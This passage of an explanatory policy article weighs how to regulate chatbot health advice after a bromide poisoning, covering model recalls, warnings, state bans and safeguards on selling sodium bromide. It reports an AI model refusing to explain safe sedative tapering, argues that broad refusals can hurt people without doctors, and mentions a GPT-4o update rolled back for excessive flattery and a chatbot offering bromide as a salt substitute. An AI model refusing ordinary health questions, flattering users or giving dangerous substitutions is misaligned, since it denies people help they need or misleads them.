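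The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, but its code of practice concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A requirement to test for everyday poisonings would need to be added or come from another law.

### Recalling an answer

A chatbot company can withdraw a faulty model much faster than Massengill recovered its elixir. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model too flattering. The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the company if it refuses.

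But withdrawing a model doesn't warn people who have already read its advice. In 1937 FDA inspectors went through order slips to find the elixir's buyers. A chatbot company could search its saved conversations for replies that offered bromide as a substitute, then send those users a warning. This recall would be unusually effective, but the company would have to search private health conversations. Limiting the search to one substance and having a program send the warnings would reduce the intrusion.

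A company can't do this for a model whose weights people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't find everyone who still runs the old one.

### Banning the advice or the substance

Some American states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, although licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as paperwork. A bill introduced in New York in 2025 would make chatbot owners liable for advice that only a licensed professional may give, even if a notice tells users that they are talking to a machine. The bill might well apply to a chatbot that sets someone's dose of a prescription drug. It would be harder to apply to advice about bromide, because saying what can replace chloride does not require a medical licence.

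By contrast, the FDA's withdrawal of bromide medicines kept bromide out of products that people swallowed, whoever had recommended it. The equivalent today would be to control online sales of sodium bromide, which would protect people whether they got the idea of taking it from a chatbot, a forum or an 1871 journal.

Hot tub owners and chemists have good reasons to buy sodium bromide. The EU requires sellers and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that people can use to make explosives. A similar rule for sodium bromide would probably have missed this man, because he needed no more than the owner of a small hot tub might order.

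Sellers could add a clear warning to the listing and the container that sodium bromide is not a substitute for table salt. They could also add a bittering agent to the grade sold for pools, as some American states require for antifreeze. The bitterness would make the powder useless as a seasoning, even to someone who ignored the warning. Manufacturers would first need to check that the additive survives storage and does no harm in the water, and laboratories would still need the pure chemical. It would be unreasonable to do this for every substance a chatbot might name, so regulators would have to choose those that people could plausibly mistake for food.

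### The case against strict rules

Strict rules could also block good advice. Some of the people in KFF's poll had turned to AI because they could not afford a doctor, and in parts of India or Nigeria the nearest doctor may be hours away. If a chatbot refuses to answer, these people may have nobody else to ask. *IatroBench* recorded one such refusal, in which a model would not tell a patient how to reduce a sedative safely.

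Whether a rule helps depends on which answers it removes. Suppose that in a million health conversations a chatbot causes 20 injuries and prevents 30. A rule that made it refuse half of all questions, regardless of danger, would avoid 10 injuries but allow 15 others. A rule that removed one answer in 100, including half of the dangerous ones, would also avoid 10 injuries but allow less than one other injury on average. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how many injuries chatbots cause or prevent. Still, the example suggests that a narrow rule about industrial chemicals in food is much easier to justify than a general ban on medical advice.

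The threat of lawsuits can push companies towards broad caution. A company is more likely to be sued over a harmful answer than over a refusal, even if the refusal hurts more people. It may therefore tell everyone to see a doctor or call a poison control centre, but the French centres already get more such calls than they can easily handle.

People who can't get an answer from a well-known chatbot may also turn to a downloaded model without its safeguards. The 1952 paper on bromide predicted a similar switch, from barbiturates back to bromide. No one knows how many chatbot users would switch. Running a model at home takes some effort, but websites can offer the same models with no installation, and many people would use a search engine instead.

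That argument is strong against rules that make chatbots refuse ordinary health questions, but much weaker against a required hazard warning. A chemist who reads one extra sentence about bromide still gets his answer and has little reason to look for another chatbot.
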